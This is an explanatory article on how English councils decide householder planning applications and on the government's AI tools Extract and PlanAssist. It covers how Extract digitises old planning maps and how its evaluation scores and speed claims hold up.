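# The UK government's AI tools for England's planning system: Extract and Augmented Planning Decisions (PlanAssist)

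## How a home extension gets planning permission in England

On 17 June 2026 the UK government announced two AI tools for England's planning system in a press release headed *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Extract, which turns scanned planning documents and maps into digital records, became available to every council. Augmented Planning Decisions (APD, known since October 2026 as PlanAssist) checks applications for home improvements against planning policy and drafts an assessment. In June it was in early testing with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils, and the government hoped it would cut an average case from eight weeks to four.

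Both tools take over parts of a job that council staff mostly do by hand. The local planning authority, usually the district, borough or unitary council, normally decides whether a building project in England can go ahead. A council planning officer assesses each application and either makes the decision or recommends one. A householder application seeks permission to extend or alter an existing home, for example with a rear extension, a loft conversion or a conservatory. Many home improvements need no application because national legislation grants permission in advance for certain kinds of work. Planners call these permissions permitted development rights.

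An application's assessment time is the hours an officer spends working on it. Its decision time is the days or weeks from a valid application to the decision, including a lot of waiting, some of it required by law.

### Submitting a valid application

The owner of a terraced house needs planning permission for a rear extension that is too large for permitted development. Under the government's guidance, *Making an application*, she must send the council a completed form, the fee, plans and drawings, a certificate of ownership, and anything else on the council's published list of local requirements. The location plan is typically at a scale of 1:1250 or 1:2500, with a red line around the site. On the certificate, she states who owns the land and confirms that she has notified any other owners. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information on the certificate is an offence, with a fine of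 up to £5,000.

Simple mistakes hold up applications at this point. Thurrock Council's *Householder planning applications* warns residents about missing or inaccurate plans, drawings that aren't to a recognised scale, a wrong or unpaid fee, a location plan without the red line, and plans that leave out the neighbours' windows. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which is responsible for planning in England, says in *Data-driven development management* (2026) that details arrive incomplete or are hard to find, and officers have to chase them.

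Under *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015*, a council has eight weeks to decide any application that is not for major development, starting on the day after it receives a valid one. An application counts as received once the applicant has submitted every required document and paid the fee, so the eight weeks include any time a complete application spends waiting to be checked. If the owner's last document and her fee arrive on Monday 7 September 2026, the council has until Monday 2 November to decide.

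### Publicity, comments and the site visit

The council must now tell people about the proposal. For an ordinary householder application, the 2015 Order requires it either to display a notice on or near the site for at least 21 days or to serve notice on the adjoining owners or occupiers. It must also publish the details on its website. If the extension conflicts with the area's adopted planning policies or affects a public right of way, the council must both display a site notice and publish a notice in a newspaper.

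In practice, the public has at least 21 days to comment. The council may not decide the application until 21 days after the site notice went up or the neighbours received their letters, not counting public holidays. Newspaper and website notices carry a 14-day period, which runs alongside the 21 days. The council must take into account any comments that arrive within these periods. It may also consider late ones, according to the government's guidance *Consultation and pre-decision matters*. Anyone may comment, whether or not they live nearby. Public bodies that the council must consult by law normally have 21 days as well.

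If an application arrives on Monday 7 September and the letters reach the neighbours on Monday 14 September, the 21 days end on Sunday 4 October. The earliest lawful decision date is then Monday 5 October, four weeks after the application arrived. The council could bring that date forward by sending the letters sooner, but not by using software to assess the application faster.

Councils differ in how they fit the site visit around this period. At Guildford Borough Council, a caseworker visits the site, reads all the comments, writes a report and recommends a decision, according to *The consultation period*. At Warwick District Council, the visit can start the consultation period. Where the law requires a site notice, as it does for development in a conservation area, the case officer puts it up during the visit, according to the council's *How does planning application consultation work?*.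 If the officer could not get to the house until 28 September, the council could not decide before 19 October, six weeks into the eight it has to make a decision.

### Constraints on the site, and why old paper still binds

Before weighing the design, the officer has to find out which special restrictions apply to the property. Planners call these constraints. There are many kinds, and Extract deals with three.

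A conservation area is an area of special architectural or historic interest whose character or appearance the council has decided to preserve or enhance. Owners can still build there, but the council must give special attention to the effect on the area's character, so a dormer window or a change of brick that would draw no comment elsewhere may decide whether the council grants permission.

An Article 4 direction removes some permitted development rights from a defined area or property. The owner then has to apply for planning permission for work, such as replacing windows or paving a front garden, that owners a street away may do without applying.

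A tree preservation order protects particular trees, groups of trees or woodland. Nobody may fell, lop, uproot or wilfully damage a protected tree without the council's consent, which complicates building an extension whose foundations would cut through the tree's roots.

Once a council has designated a conservation area or confirmed an order, it stays in force until someone cancels or varies it, and the boundary that counts is the one on the map adopted at the time. O'Malley's *Here's how the government is using AI* gives the example of Queen's Club Gardens in London, which has been under an Article 4 designation since 1981. An officer dealing with an application there still has to know about it. Many such records, O'Malley writes, remain on paper in filing cabinets, with handwritten notes in the margins and crossings-out, and a tree map may carry a separate note on the species of each tree.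 The officer often has to work out whether a house falls inside or outside a line that somebody drew by hand decades ago. If the officer gets this wrong, they may apply the wrong policies, or the council may fail to put up a notice the law requires.

### The legal test

By law, the officer must follow the development plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. The development plan is the set of adopted planning policies for the area, mainly the council's own local plan. It might contain a policy on how far a rear extension may project, or on how much daylight a neighbour should keep. If two policies in the plan conflict, the one in the more recently adopted document prevails.

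A material consideration is anything relevant to the planning decision. The category is very wide, according to the government's guidance *Determining a planning application*, and can include the site's planning history and neighbours' comments. But the courts have generally held that planning concerns the use of land in the public interest, so a fall in the value of the house next door or the loss of a private right to light does not count. Objections, however many, are not grounds for refusal unless they rest on valid planning reasons. The decision maker decides how much weight to give each consideration, and the courts will not interfere with that judgement if it is reasonable.

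National policy is one of these considerations. The government published a new National Planning Policy Framework on 17 August 2026, and the planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, set out its main elements in a letter to the Planning Inspectorate, which hears planning appeals. Pennycook (2026) wrote in *The New National Planning Policy Framework* that decision makers should grant permission for proposals within towns and other settlements unless adverse effects would substantially outweigh the benefits. Specified exemptions apply, but this policy would normally favour a rear extension in a town.

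Some of this work is close to looking things up, such as checking the depth of the extension, the distance to the boundary and the limit in the local plan. Other parts require judgement. For example, two competent officers can disagree, within the law, about whether a roof extension harms the character of a Victorian terrace.

### The report and the sign-off

The officer explains the reasoning in an officer report, which describes the proposal, weighs it against policy, deals with the comments and recommends approval or refusal. If the council refuses permission, its decision notice must state the full reasons clearly and precisely and identify the relevant development plan policies. An approval notice need not give reasons, but under government guidance the supporting paperwork must show clearly how the council reached its decision. A neighbour who wants to know why an extension was approved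 would therefore usually look in the officer report.

An authorised officer then signs off the decision on the council's behalf. Councillors have long delegated most planning decisions to officers. In January to March 2026, officers made 65,900 of the 68,400 decisions in England, or 96%, compared with around 75% in 2000, according to MHCLG's quarterly release, *Planning applications in England* (2026). Until recently, each council set its own rules for which cases went to its planning committee instead. A local councillor might be able to call a case in, or a certain number of objections might send it there.

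New regulations under the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 end that discretion for home extensions. Government guidance on them appears in *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions*. Officers must decide every householder application, and nobody can refer one to the committee, according to Telford & Wrekin Council's *Scheme of Delegation*. Rossendale Borough Council says the scheme takes effect on 31 October 2026. Decisions will therefore depend more on the officer's assessment than before, and the government has promised that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment that APD produces.

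### When eight weeks is not enough

The council and the owner can agree a longer period in writing, for example if the officer wants the extension pulled back half a metre and the owner needs time to have the plans redrawn. If they don't agree a longer period and the eight weeks run out, the owner can appeal to the Secretary of State over the council's failure to decide. If she doesn't appeal and still has no decision after 16 weeks, she gets her fee back.

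The applicant and the council both have reasons to agree to more time. The government's target for deciding an appeal is 26 weeks, so an applicant offered another fortnight is usually better off accepting. For the council, a decision within the agreed period counts as on time, and the Secretary of State can formally designate a council as underperforming if it decides fewer than 70% of its non-major applications on time.

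Counting agreed extensions as on time makes the headline performance figures look better than the eight-week limit alone would. In the year to March 2026, councils decided 93% of householder applications within eight weeks or the agreed time. Roughly 10,600 of the 151,900 decisions were late even by that measure. In the same release, MHCLG does not publish how many householder decisions met the original eight weeks, but it does publish the figure for "other" developments, which include householder cases, changes of use and some smaller categories. In January to March 2026, councils decided 90% of that group on time with extensions counted and 56% without. Householder cases made up 49% of all decisions in the quarter, and so well over half of this group, which means the householder figure without extensions is probably not far from 56%, though it could be somewhat higher.

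Performance also varies widely between councils. Excluding outliers, the share of "other" applications that a council decided within the statutory eight weeks ranged from 11% to 96%. These percentages measure only how often councils met a deadline, not how many weeks a typical householder waits.

### How many applications there are

Councils in England received 315,900 planning applications in the year to March 2026, 5% fewer than the year before, and decided 298,100. Householder developments accounted for 51% of the decisions, and councils granted 90% of them. MHCLG does not break down the applications received by type.

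The government's June announcement put applications at around 350,000 a year, about a tenth above the official count, most likely because it used an old figure. Applications have fallen steeply since a peak in early 2021, and even the total for the year to March 2025 works out at about 332,000.

In November 2026 MHCLG gave a total of more than 500,000 a year, without saying what it included. The official count covers applications for full and outline permission, for approval of details left over from an outline permission, and for changes to conditions. Councils also handle requests to sign off conditions, certificates that a development is lawful, consents for work on protected trees, and "prior approval" applications, in which a council checks certain details of a permitted development. The larger number probably comes from including these other types. Prior approvals, at 5,200 a quarter,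 would account for only about a ninth of the gap.

The announcement's claim that householder applications make up "nearly 70%" of the total is harder to reconcile with the official figures. The 151,900 householder decisions would be 43% of 350,000 applications, or 30% of 500,000. Somebody may have mistaken the share of the whole "other" group for the householder share. MHCLG does not state the size of that group in the text of its release, but it can be estimated from the figures for performance agreements, which include extensions of time and similar arrangements. In January to March 2026, these applied to 77% of major decisions, 54% of minor ones, 37% of "other" ones and 43% of all decisions together. If major schemes were 3% or 4% of the total, "other" developments must have made up about 70% to produce that overall average. Rounding could shift this estimate by several points, and the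 government gave no source for its own figure. In the official statistics, householder applications account for about half of councils' decisions.

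## August 2024 to June 2025: building a tool that reads old planning documents

The government's early experiments with AI in planning focused on reading documents, which is much of an officer's work on an application. In 2024 MHCLG and Faculty, a company that builds AI systems for clients, spent six weeks testing whether AI could find specific facts in local plans. The project covered 100 plans totalling more than 120,000 pages, an average of about 1,200 pages each.

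Faculty built a chatbot that searched the plans and answered questions from what it found. The team tested it with numerical questions, such as how many homes a council intended to build, and open questions, such as what the council was doing about climate change. According to MHCLG's *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the planning process* (2024), the chatbot gave the right number of homes 59% of the time for a specific period and 76% of the time for the whole life of the plan, normally 15 years. Its answers on climate change were right 43% of the time.

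MHCLG did not publish the number of questions or the rules for marking them. This matters most for the climate question, where the score depends a good deal on what the marker accepts as correct. Even at the best of the three scores, a planner would have received one wrong answer in four.

Faculty also ran a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text) over all the pages to produce a standard table of contents for local plans. Councils organise their plans differently, so a standard table of contents makes it easier to find the same policy in two plans.

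MHCLG concluded that AI had promise for this kind of work but that the results depended on the quality of the input data. The scores are now only of historical interest, because language models have improved greatly since mid-2024, but the point about data remained relevant. In its next project, MHCLG tried to produce better data. Faculty came back in 2025 to work on the tool that became APD.

### Choosing the problem

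MHCLG's Planning Data team runs the Planning Data platform, the national website that publishes standardised planning data from councils. In November 2024 the team began talking to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a group in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that builds AI tools for the public sector. According to MHCLG's *Extract* (2025), i.AI suggested more than 20 ideas, and turning historical planning documents into structured data stood out.

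Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026) gives a slightly different account. Boring Magic is the consultancy of a product strategist who worked on MHCLG's team. According to the consultancy, the team had pitched the idea before i.AI drew up the list, and i.AI then ranked it first after comparing the likely impact and feasibility of all the options.

Converting the old orders and maps is an attractive task for such a tool because they are still legally binding, councils hold large numbers of them, and the time it takes to convert one can be measured. Boring Magic reports that in one exercise the Planning Data team took one to two hours to draw the boundary of a single conservation area by hand. The government has since used that figure as the comparison for nearly every claim about Extract's speed.

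### An eight-week experiment that took twelve

The two teams planned an eight-week experiment only to find out whether the technology worked, with no users and no finished product. They set targets for the text, the dates, the shape of the boundary and its position on the map. They used openly licensed planning documents as their material.

They also built a test set that paired each old document with its matching modern digital record. These records served as the correct answers, so i.AI could try a new model or a code change and see at once whether the scores went up or down. The set had to be varied enough to include awkward documents and small enough to run repeatedly.

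The team quickly solved the problem of extracting text. The maps were much harder, so the team added four weeks to work on them. The hardest part was working out where on the ground an old map belongs.

At the end of the twelve weeks, MHCLG reported that the prototype had extracted all the expected text fields and identified 94% of dates correctly. The team assessed shapes using intersection over union, which divides the area that two shapes share by the total area they cover together. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't touch score 0. Of the boundaries that the software traced, 90% scored at least 0.8. A 100-metre square shifted 11 metres sideways also scores 0.8, so a boundary with that score is close but not necessarily exact.

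For position, the team started with a fixed limit of 15 metres and later replaced it with a relative one. The centre of the shape now had to be within a distance of the true centre equal to 10% of the true shape's diameter. The prototype passed this revised test, with 82% of shapes within the limit. The change makes some sense, since an error of 15 metres hardly matters for a conservation area that covers a whole village but is disastrous for a single house. However, the new limit allows an error of 80 metres for an area 800 metres across.

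The team probably scored the shapes before placing them on the modern map, because fewer boundaries passed the location test than the shape test. Had the shapes been scored on the map, nearly all those that overlapped their targets by 0.8 would also have had their centres within the 10% limit. If both percentages cover the same documents, between 72% and 82% of the boundaries passed both tests. That was a strong result for twelve weeks' work, but officers would still have to repair a substantial minority of the boundaries.

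### From a scan to a shape

Extract works from a digital scan or photograph, so someone still has to digitise the paper or microfiche. The user chooses one of three document types (conservation area, Article 4 direction or tree preservation order) and uploads the file.

Extract first processes the text by running the document through Gemini, Google's AI model, which can work with images as well as words. Older text-recognition software has trouble with the handwritten notes and crossings-out on these documents, but Gemini handles them fairly well and can pick out the title, the dates and the place that the document concerns. A technique called structured outputs then forces the answer into the format that the Planning Data platform uses. The answer can still be wrong even though its format is correct. For example, a date field will contain a date, but it may be the wrong one from elsewhere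 in the document.

Next, the software finds the map in the file and crops it out. According to i.AI's 2026 *Extract evaluation*, this almost always works unless the document has no map or the map runs across several pages.

Then Extract has to trace the boundary. Gemini uses the text to work out which mark on the map matters. This might be a red line around a terrace, a shaded area over a park, or the even-numbered houses from 32 to 66 (Larter, 2025, *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*). Extract does the tracing with OpenCV, a library of standard image-processing routines, and Segment Anything, a model from Meta that outlines objects in a picture. i.AI steers Segment Anything by giving it one or more points, or a box, to show where the object is. The result is a polygon, a closed shape stored as a list of points. At this stage the points are only positions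 on the scanned image.

Extract has trouble with crowded maps, dotted lines and hatching. In i.AI's tests, it failed on a map of the Regent's Canal conservation area in Camden that also showed a proposed second conservation area and several categories of building, each in its own colour.

Separately, Extract works out which part of the country the map shows. Gemini reads street names and other labels, and the software looks them up through Google Maps and Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, to fetch a modern map of the same neighbourhood. This lookup depends on names, so Extract could not locate the map in one tree preservation order from Stoke-on-Trent, which had no road names or addresses and did not name the council.

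An image-matching model then finds features that appear on both the old map and the modern one. From these, the software calculates how to convert the polygon into real-world coordinates. Finally, an officer checks the draft against the original and corrects it. Tracing the boundary and locating the map are independent steps, so when one goes wrong the officer can often still use the other.

There is good evidence that splitting the job into steps works better than giving a language model the whole document and asking for the coordinates. *Plan2Map* (Degen, Deb and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 208 Article 4 directions from 29 English planning authorities, the oldest from 1958. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working alone, produced a boundary with an overlap of 0.8 or better in only 1.4% of cases, and its median error was 480 metres. The researchers' own system, which uses much the same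 kinds of parts as Extract, reached 0.8 in 67.8% of cases, with a median error of under 5 metres. It was also cheaper, at about 4 US cents a document against nearly 11. The study didn't test Extract itself, and a newer model may do better unaided.

### How matched points put a boundary on the map

Georeferencing means matching an image of a map to real-world coordinates. A point on a scan has only a pixel position. To convert that position to coordinates, the software needs ground control points, which are features such as road junctions or building corners that it can find on both the old map and a modern one.

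Take an invented scan with three such features. The map coordinates are in metres east and north of a fixed corner.

| Feature | Pixels across (x) | Pixels down (y) | Metres east | Metres north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church Street junction | 200 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Corner of the school | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 400 |
| Mill Lane junction | 200 | 800 | 100 | 100 |

MHCLG describes the software as stretching and rotating the shape into place, and O'Malley adds that it can skew the scan to fit. An affine transformation can do all of these things. It has the form:

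east = a·x + b·y + c

north = d·x + e·y + f

There are six unknown numbers, and each matched point supplies two equations. Three points are therefore enough to fix all six, as long as they don't lie on a straight line. Here the answer is simple:

east = 0.5x

north = 500 − 0.5y

Each pixel covers half a metre. The minus sign is there because pixel numbers increase down the image, while map coordinates increase upwards. If one corner of a protected area is 600 pixels across and 600 down, its map position is 300 metres east and 200 metres north.

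Now suppose that the software confuses the Mill Lane junction with a similar junction 60 metres further east. It records the third point as 160 metres east instead of 100. The sums still work out perfectly, because an affine transformation can fit any three points that don't lie in a line, and so nothing in the arithmetic gives the mistake away. But the first equation becomes:

east = 0.5x + 0.1y − 20

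The corner of the protected area is now 340 metres east, 40 metres from where it should be, which could be six or seven houses on a terraced street. If the area is a 100-metre square with that corner at its bottom right, the top edge moves 20 metres and the bottom edge 40 metres, slanting the square. Its overlap with the true area falls to 0.54, even though the tracing was flawless.

The usual way to guard against false matches is to find many more than three matches and check which ones agree. Degen and colleagues do this with a standard method called RANSAC. The software picks a few matches at random, calculates a transformation from them, and counts how many of the remaining matches fit it. It repeats this many times and keeps the transformation that fits the most matches. In the example, a transformation based on correct matches would fit nearly all the other correct matches but miss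 the false Mill Lane junction by 60 metres, so the software could discard that match.

This works only if there are plenty of good matches. A rural map may show a lane, a stream and one barn, and a map from the 1960s may show buildings that have since gone. i.AI found that Extract struggles in both situations. But in the *Plan2Map* tests, matching the maps cut the median error to about 5 metres, from 176 metres when only place names were looked up.

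Council staff who tried Extract in late 2025 valued its georeferencing most, according to *Weeknotes for Extract planning data* (Messer, 2025). Georeferencing is the slowest and hardest part of the job to do by hand, and one staff member estimated a 95% chance of getting a feature's position completely wrong after a bad start.

### The prototype of 2025 and the tool of 2026

The tool that councils received in June 2026 follows the same outline as the June 2025 prototype, but i.AI and MHCLG replaced or added several parts.

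One of these was the matching model. In 2025 Larter gave LoFTR as an example of the models Extract used to match features, and a year later O'Malley named MatchAnything. Its developers trained it on pairs of images that look different but show the same thing, such as a place by day and by night, or a normal photograph and a thermal one. An old hand-drawn map and a modern digital map are such a pair. O'Malley gives the example of a hand-drawn map of part of Hampstead, which the software matched even though it was upside down.

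The prototype could handle only areas. By early November 2025 i.AI had added individual trees, which Extract records as points with details such as the species. This was important for tree preservation orders, because a single order may protect several hundred trees. i.AI also began using a language model to choose between addresses when a search returned more than one.

In December 2025 the team moved to Gemini 3 Pro. For tree preservation orders, it compared a single request to the new model with its existing multi-step method, which used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Messer reports that over hundreds of examples the single request took about as long and found the trees more accurately. Newer models can evidently take over some of the steps that i.AI engineered separately. But the test only covered finding trees on the scanned map, and Extract still has to work out where that map belongs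 on the ground.

The largest change for users was the addition of editing tools. The team left these out of the first version it gave council staff, in November 2025, to see whether the drafts were good enough without editing. They weren't, and within weeks the team had added tools to draw, move, rotate and cut shapes, snap lines to map features, and switch to a satellite view.

In the version now open to councils, the user reviews each part of the draft in turn, with the original document in a separate window, and marks that part as complete. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) says the user must complete this review before exporting the record to the council's own systems or the Planning Data platform. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026), published two months earlier, explains that officers will rely on the data in live planning work only if it meets the standards they would apply themselves.

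### Queen's Club Gardens, 1981

According to Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Queen's Club Gardens Character Profile* (2004), the Article 4 direction at Queen's Club Gardens, in west London, dates from 3 July 1981 and covers only six houses, 1 to 6 Queen's Club Terrace, though its name suggests a larger area. The houses stand in a far larger conservation area that includes 33 blocks of mansion flats. The council designated the conservation area in 1975 and has extended it twice.

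For those six houses, Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Queens Club Gardens Article 4 Direction* removes permitted development rights for changing the roof, gable and dormer at the front, building extensions at the rear, and painting brickwork that has never been painted.

To turn this into data, an officer chooses "Article 4 direction" and uploads the scan. Extract has to find the title, the date and the rights that the direction removes. MHCLG's specification for these records defines the start date as the day the direction came into force, so 3 July 1981 would be entered as 1981-07-03. The rights are entered as short codes from a fixed list, separated by semicolons. A document from 1981 can't use those codes, because the present national list of permitted development rights dates from 2015, so the model has to match the old wording to modern categories. i.AI treats this as a multiple-choice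 question, which makes the answer easy for an officer to check but also makes it easy for the model to choose a slightly wrong category.

The software then crops out the map and looks for the boundary. A tool that relied on the direction's title could easily outline the whole of Queen's Club Gardens, but the correct boundary is a small shape around one short terrace.

The map should be fairly easy to locate if the scan shows any street names, such as the nearby Greyhound Road or Musard Road. The neighbourhood also suits the matching model because many of its buildings have stood since the 1880s and 1890s, so their outlines should look much the same on a 1981 map as on a current one.

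Once it has enough matched points, Extract converts the polygon into a list of coordinates. For another small Article 4 area in west London, roughly 70 metres by 30, the record that MHCLG publishes has 14 pairs of longitude and latitude, beginning with −0.18495, 51.49925. The last pair repeats the first to close the shape.

O'Malley writes that Extract turned the Queen's Club Gardens scan into a digital shape in a couple of minutes. He doesn't give a figure for how closely the shape fitted, and with an area this small, the officer most needs to check the fit. If each of the six houses is 6 metres wide, a shape that has shifted 12 metres along the street leaves out two of them. Their owners could then conclude from the digital map that they were free to paint their brickwork.

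If the record is correct, an officer who receives an application for 3 Queen's Club Terrace can see the restriction as soon as the address appears on the map. A house on Musard Road is in the same conservation area, but this direction does not apply to it.

### Forty seconds, three minutes and 10p

Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced Extract at London Tech Week on 9 June 2025. According to *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025), the government expected to offer the tool to every council by spring 2026. It also planned to extend Extract to all types of planning document, to help councils digitise them all by the end of 2026.

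Extract does not process planning applications, though readers of the press release could easily conclude that it does, because the release presented the tool alongside the government's figure of 350,000 applications a year. Any effect on decision times is indirect. An officer may find a restriction sooner, or an applicant may learn of it before submitting the form.

By then the government had published two different speeds for the tool. On 19 April 2025, *Experimental AI could help councils meet housing targets by digitising records* gave the first: Extract, then in early testing, took 40 seconds to do what typically took a planner one to two hours. The government gave no details of the documents it had used, or of whether the 40 seconds included placing a boundary on the map. Larter, a policy director at Google DeepMind, repeated the figure on the day of Starmer's speech.

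The government's own release that day gave a different figure for Extract, three minutes per record including maps, from trials at Hillingdon, Nuneaton and Bedworth, and Exeter councils. This figure is the better one because it comes from named councils and covers the difficult part of the job. It also contradicts the release's opening claim that the tool could scan "hundreds of files in seconds". At three minutes each, a hundred files take five hours, which is perhaps where the government got its estimate of around 100 records a day.

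Three days later MHCLG gave the time as under three minutes and added a cost of about 10p. Like the earlier figures, this time covered only the software's part of the work. It is not directly comparable with the one to two hours for manual work, because a person working on a conservation area produces a finished record in that time, while an officer still has to check Extract's draft.

Boring Magic later reported that in tests with council staff, the time for each document fell from around an hour to between 3 and 15 minutes. That range probably includes people's time as well as the software's. i.AI's 2026 evaluation, which separated the two, found that the software took two minutes on average and that reviewing a good draft took another 5 to 20 minutes.

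MHCLG did not break down the 10p. It most likely covers the charge for running the AI models and leaves out scanning, staff time and the cost of building the tool. i.AI estimates that England has between 190,000 and 240,000 of these records, so at 10p each the software could draft all of them for less than £25,000. Nearly all the remaining cost is in checking the drafts, since 10p pays for only 18 seconds of an officer's time at a wage of £20 an hour.

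## June 2025 to December 2026: testing Extract and opening it to every council

After Starmer's announcement, MHCLG and i.AI had to find out whether council staff could work with Extract's drafts. A member of the team visited West Oxfordshire District Council in August 2025 to see how its staff handled planning records. In late October the two teams began an alpha, the stage of a government project when a team tests designs with real users. They planned to spend eight weeks on it but added four more in December because, Messer writes, they still had too much to learn.

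The team drew up a list of 31 councils and approached 14 of them, half urban and half rural. It favoured councils that had published little on the Planning Data platform and so had the most left to convert. Five people from four councils tried the first version in November. They understood what to do and finished the task in under 10 minutes. They complained about the processing time, the restriction to PDF files, and the screen for comparing the draft with the original. One asked how easily the data would transfer to the council's own systems.

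By Christmas, eight people from seven councils had tested the first version or its successor. Few thought the shapes good enough to adopt, and many redrew them. The team began looking for ways to make the model produce more regular shapes with fewer points. Part of the difficulty is that officers follow different conventions, with some drawing a boundary along the edge of a road and others down the middle.

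Testers also suggested uses that the team hadn't planned for. Some wanted only the georeferencing, so that they could draw the shapes in their own mapping software, and the team began looking at a file format that would allow this. Others wanted colleagues without skills in geographic information systems (GIS), the software used for digital maps, to prepare records with Extract for a GIS officer to sign off. Councils have few GIS specialists, and many departments compete for their time.

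The most awkward finding was that some councils did not need to convert documents. They already had digital data, but it was patchy or in a different format from the national one, and nobody had time to fix it. Messer concluded that the team should go back and work out how large the problem was.

### Town halls, audits and approvals

In 2026 the team tested Extract on councils' own records. For example, it visited Adur and Worthing Councils' town hall to try the tool on their tree preservation orders. Simon Millier, the councils' head of technology and design, said the tool showed "real promise for substantial time-saving". MHCLG wrote in April that the project had made real progress only once the team worked alongside planning and GIS officers. By then Extract could handle more complex maps and larger batches of documents, and officers could check each part of a draft against the source.

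By mid-April MHCLG had also completed the accessibility audit, terms of use, and privacy and security approvals that a public service needs, and had prepared to run Extract on its own systems. The developers had started on accessibility early, adapting a map component from HM Land Registry, the government's register of land ownership, so that people who can't use a mouse could move and edit shapes with a keyboard.

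Government bodies publish algorithmic transparency records to explain how they use automated tools. *A note on the technology*, which the team wrote for councils' senior leaders and IT staff, said Extract was exempt because it does not assist, supplement or automate a decision-making process with public effect. This is a narrow reading, because although Extract doesn't assess applications, MHCLG intends officers to rely on the finished planning records when they assess them. A misplaced boundary could lead a council to apply the wrong rules to a house.

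### How i.AI scored the drafts

i.AI had published its *Extract evaluation* by the time of the public announcement in June 2026. The evaluation draws on six months of user research with more than 30 councils and on a test with 413 documents that already had digital records. For each of the three document types, i.AI chose ten councils to represent different regions and a mix of town and country. It then compared Extract's drafts with the records people had made by hand.

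For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, i.AI counted a draft as good if its boundary overlapped the existing one by at least 80%, measured by intersection over union. This time it measured the overlap on the real map, so a perfectly traced shape in the wrong place would fail.

The test for tree preservation orders was looser. At least 80% of the trees and zones (groups, areas or woodlands protected as a whole) in an order had to be roughly in the right place. That meant within 10 metres for a tree and an overlap of at least 30% for a zone. i.AI justified this by saying that zones are small and simple, which makes them hard to position precisely but easy to correct. The limits are still generous. On a street of houses 6 metres wide, a tree 10 metres out of place is in a neighbour's garden or the one beyond it. A square zone can shift sideways by just over half its width and still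 pass.

| Document type | Documents tested | Test | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | 211 | Boundary overlaps by at least 80% | 81–89% |
| Article 4 direction | 80 | Boundary overlaps by at least 80% | 40–58% |
| Article 4 direction | 80 | Rights removed are at least 80% correct | 69–88% |
| Tree preservation order | 122 | Every tree and zone is listed | 90–97% |
| Tree preservation order | 122 | At least 80% of trees and zones are close to the right place | 58–72% |

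The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Across all documents in England, i.AI expects between 59% and 72% of drafts to need only minor edits, which is the source of the government's "two thirds". i.AI based this estimate on the number of drafts that passed its mapping tests, treating a pass as a sign that the corrections would be small. It did not count the edits themselves, although MHCLG wrote at the launch that only minor edits "were needed" in about two thirds of cases.

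Extract did best on conservation areas largely because those documents were newer. Most were appraisals, which are council reports on an area's character, and their maps resemble modern ones. The Article 4 directions and tree preservation orders were scans of the originals, and councils need the tool most for these documents. Article 4 directions can also cover open land, which has fewer features to match. Degen and colleagues' research system passed the same test about two thirds of the time on a different set of Article 4 directions, which suggests that Extract could improve on its score of 40–58%.

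### Trees, dates and names

Extract was better at reading than at mapping. It listed every tree and zone in an estimated 90–97% of orders, including details, such as species, that take a person a long time to type. In a few cases it listed trees or zones that were missing from the council's record, but these turned out to be trees that had since been felled or zones that the council had removed from the order. In the remaining 3–10% of orders, Extract missed at least one tree or zone. These omissions matter more than the extra entries because an officer can easily overlook something that isn't on the screen.

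i.AI tested dates on tree preservation orders, which can carry one date for when the council made the order and another for when it confirmed it. Extract recorded the first date correctly for 93% of orders, against 66% in the councils' own records. For the second, the figures were 74% and 59%. Another 25% of the documents gave no confirmation date, and Extract correctly left the field blank. It entered a wrong date in only 1% or 2% of cases, always one that appeared elsewhere in the document. The councils' records mostly fell short because people had left fields empty, although 7% of their confirmation dates were wrong.

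Gaps in existing records made other fields hard to score. On the Planning Data platform, 16% of the records had no name and 26% had no start date. Extract copies a document's full title, which may include the parish, county and plot of land, but some testers preferred just "Tree Preservation Order E/27/99". Few of the existing records for Article 4 directions listed the rights removed, so i.AI is less confident in that score.

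### The same document, three times

Gemini can give different answers to the same request, so i.AI ran the whole test set three times. Extract produced a good draft every time for 64% of documents and a poor one every time for 22%. For the other 14%, the quality varied between runs. The evaluation's text gives this last group as around one in five, which matches the figures for Article 4 directions and tree preservation orders but not the total. Article 4 directions were again the weakest type, with 39% good every time and 42% poor every time.

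The 64% is also slightly too high for England as a whole, because conservation areas made up half the test set. Nationally, about nine in ten of these documents are tree preservation orders. With that mix, the share of documents that came out well every time drops to about 56%.

An officer who gets a poor draft could upload the document again and wait another two minutes. Among tree preservation orders, 74% had at least one good draft in three attempts, compared with roughly 65% after one. Trying again helps a little, if the officer notices that the first draft was poor.

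All these results could be too optimistic for the documents that councils still have to convert. Every document in the test already had a digital record, and i.AI assumed that the rest are similar. The rest may well be harder, since a council short of time has good reason to start with its clearest maps. Councils that had published nothing online and didn't answer i.AI's requests were under-represented. The test set also had no documents from national park authorities, except those posted by another council, and Extract has more trouble with rural maps.

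### Two minutes for a draft, half the time for a record

In its launch post, MHCLG compares the two minutes Extract takes for some document types with the two hours an officer can spend on one record. Like the earlier speed claims, this comparison leaves out the officer's work on the draft, which needs substantial repairs in about a third of cases. Most Extract runs took between one and three minutes, and a few took as long as ten.

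i.AI modelled the whole job. It assumed that making a record by hand takes between 15 minutes and two hours, most often around 40 minutes. A good draft most likely cuts that time to a quarter. For a poor draft i.AI assumed no saving at all, because it had no data on how long the larger corrections take.

For example, three typical documents take two hours by hand, at 40 minutes each. With Extract, two of the drafts are good and take 10 minutes each to finish, while the third is poor and takes the full 40 minutes. The total is one hour, half the original time, and two thirds of it is spent on the poor draft. In i.AI's full model, the saving is 40–55%.

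Even an instant draft would therefore save at most two minutes of waiting per document. If nine drafts in ten were good, the average time would fall from 20 minutes to 13.

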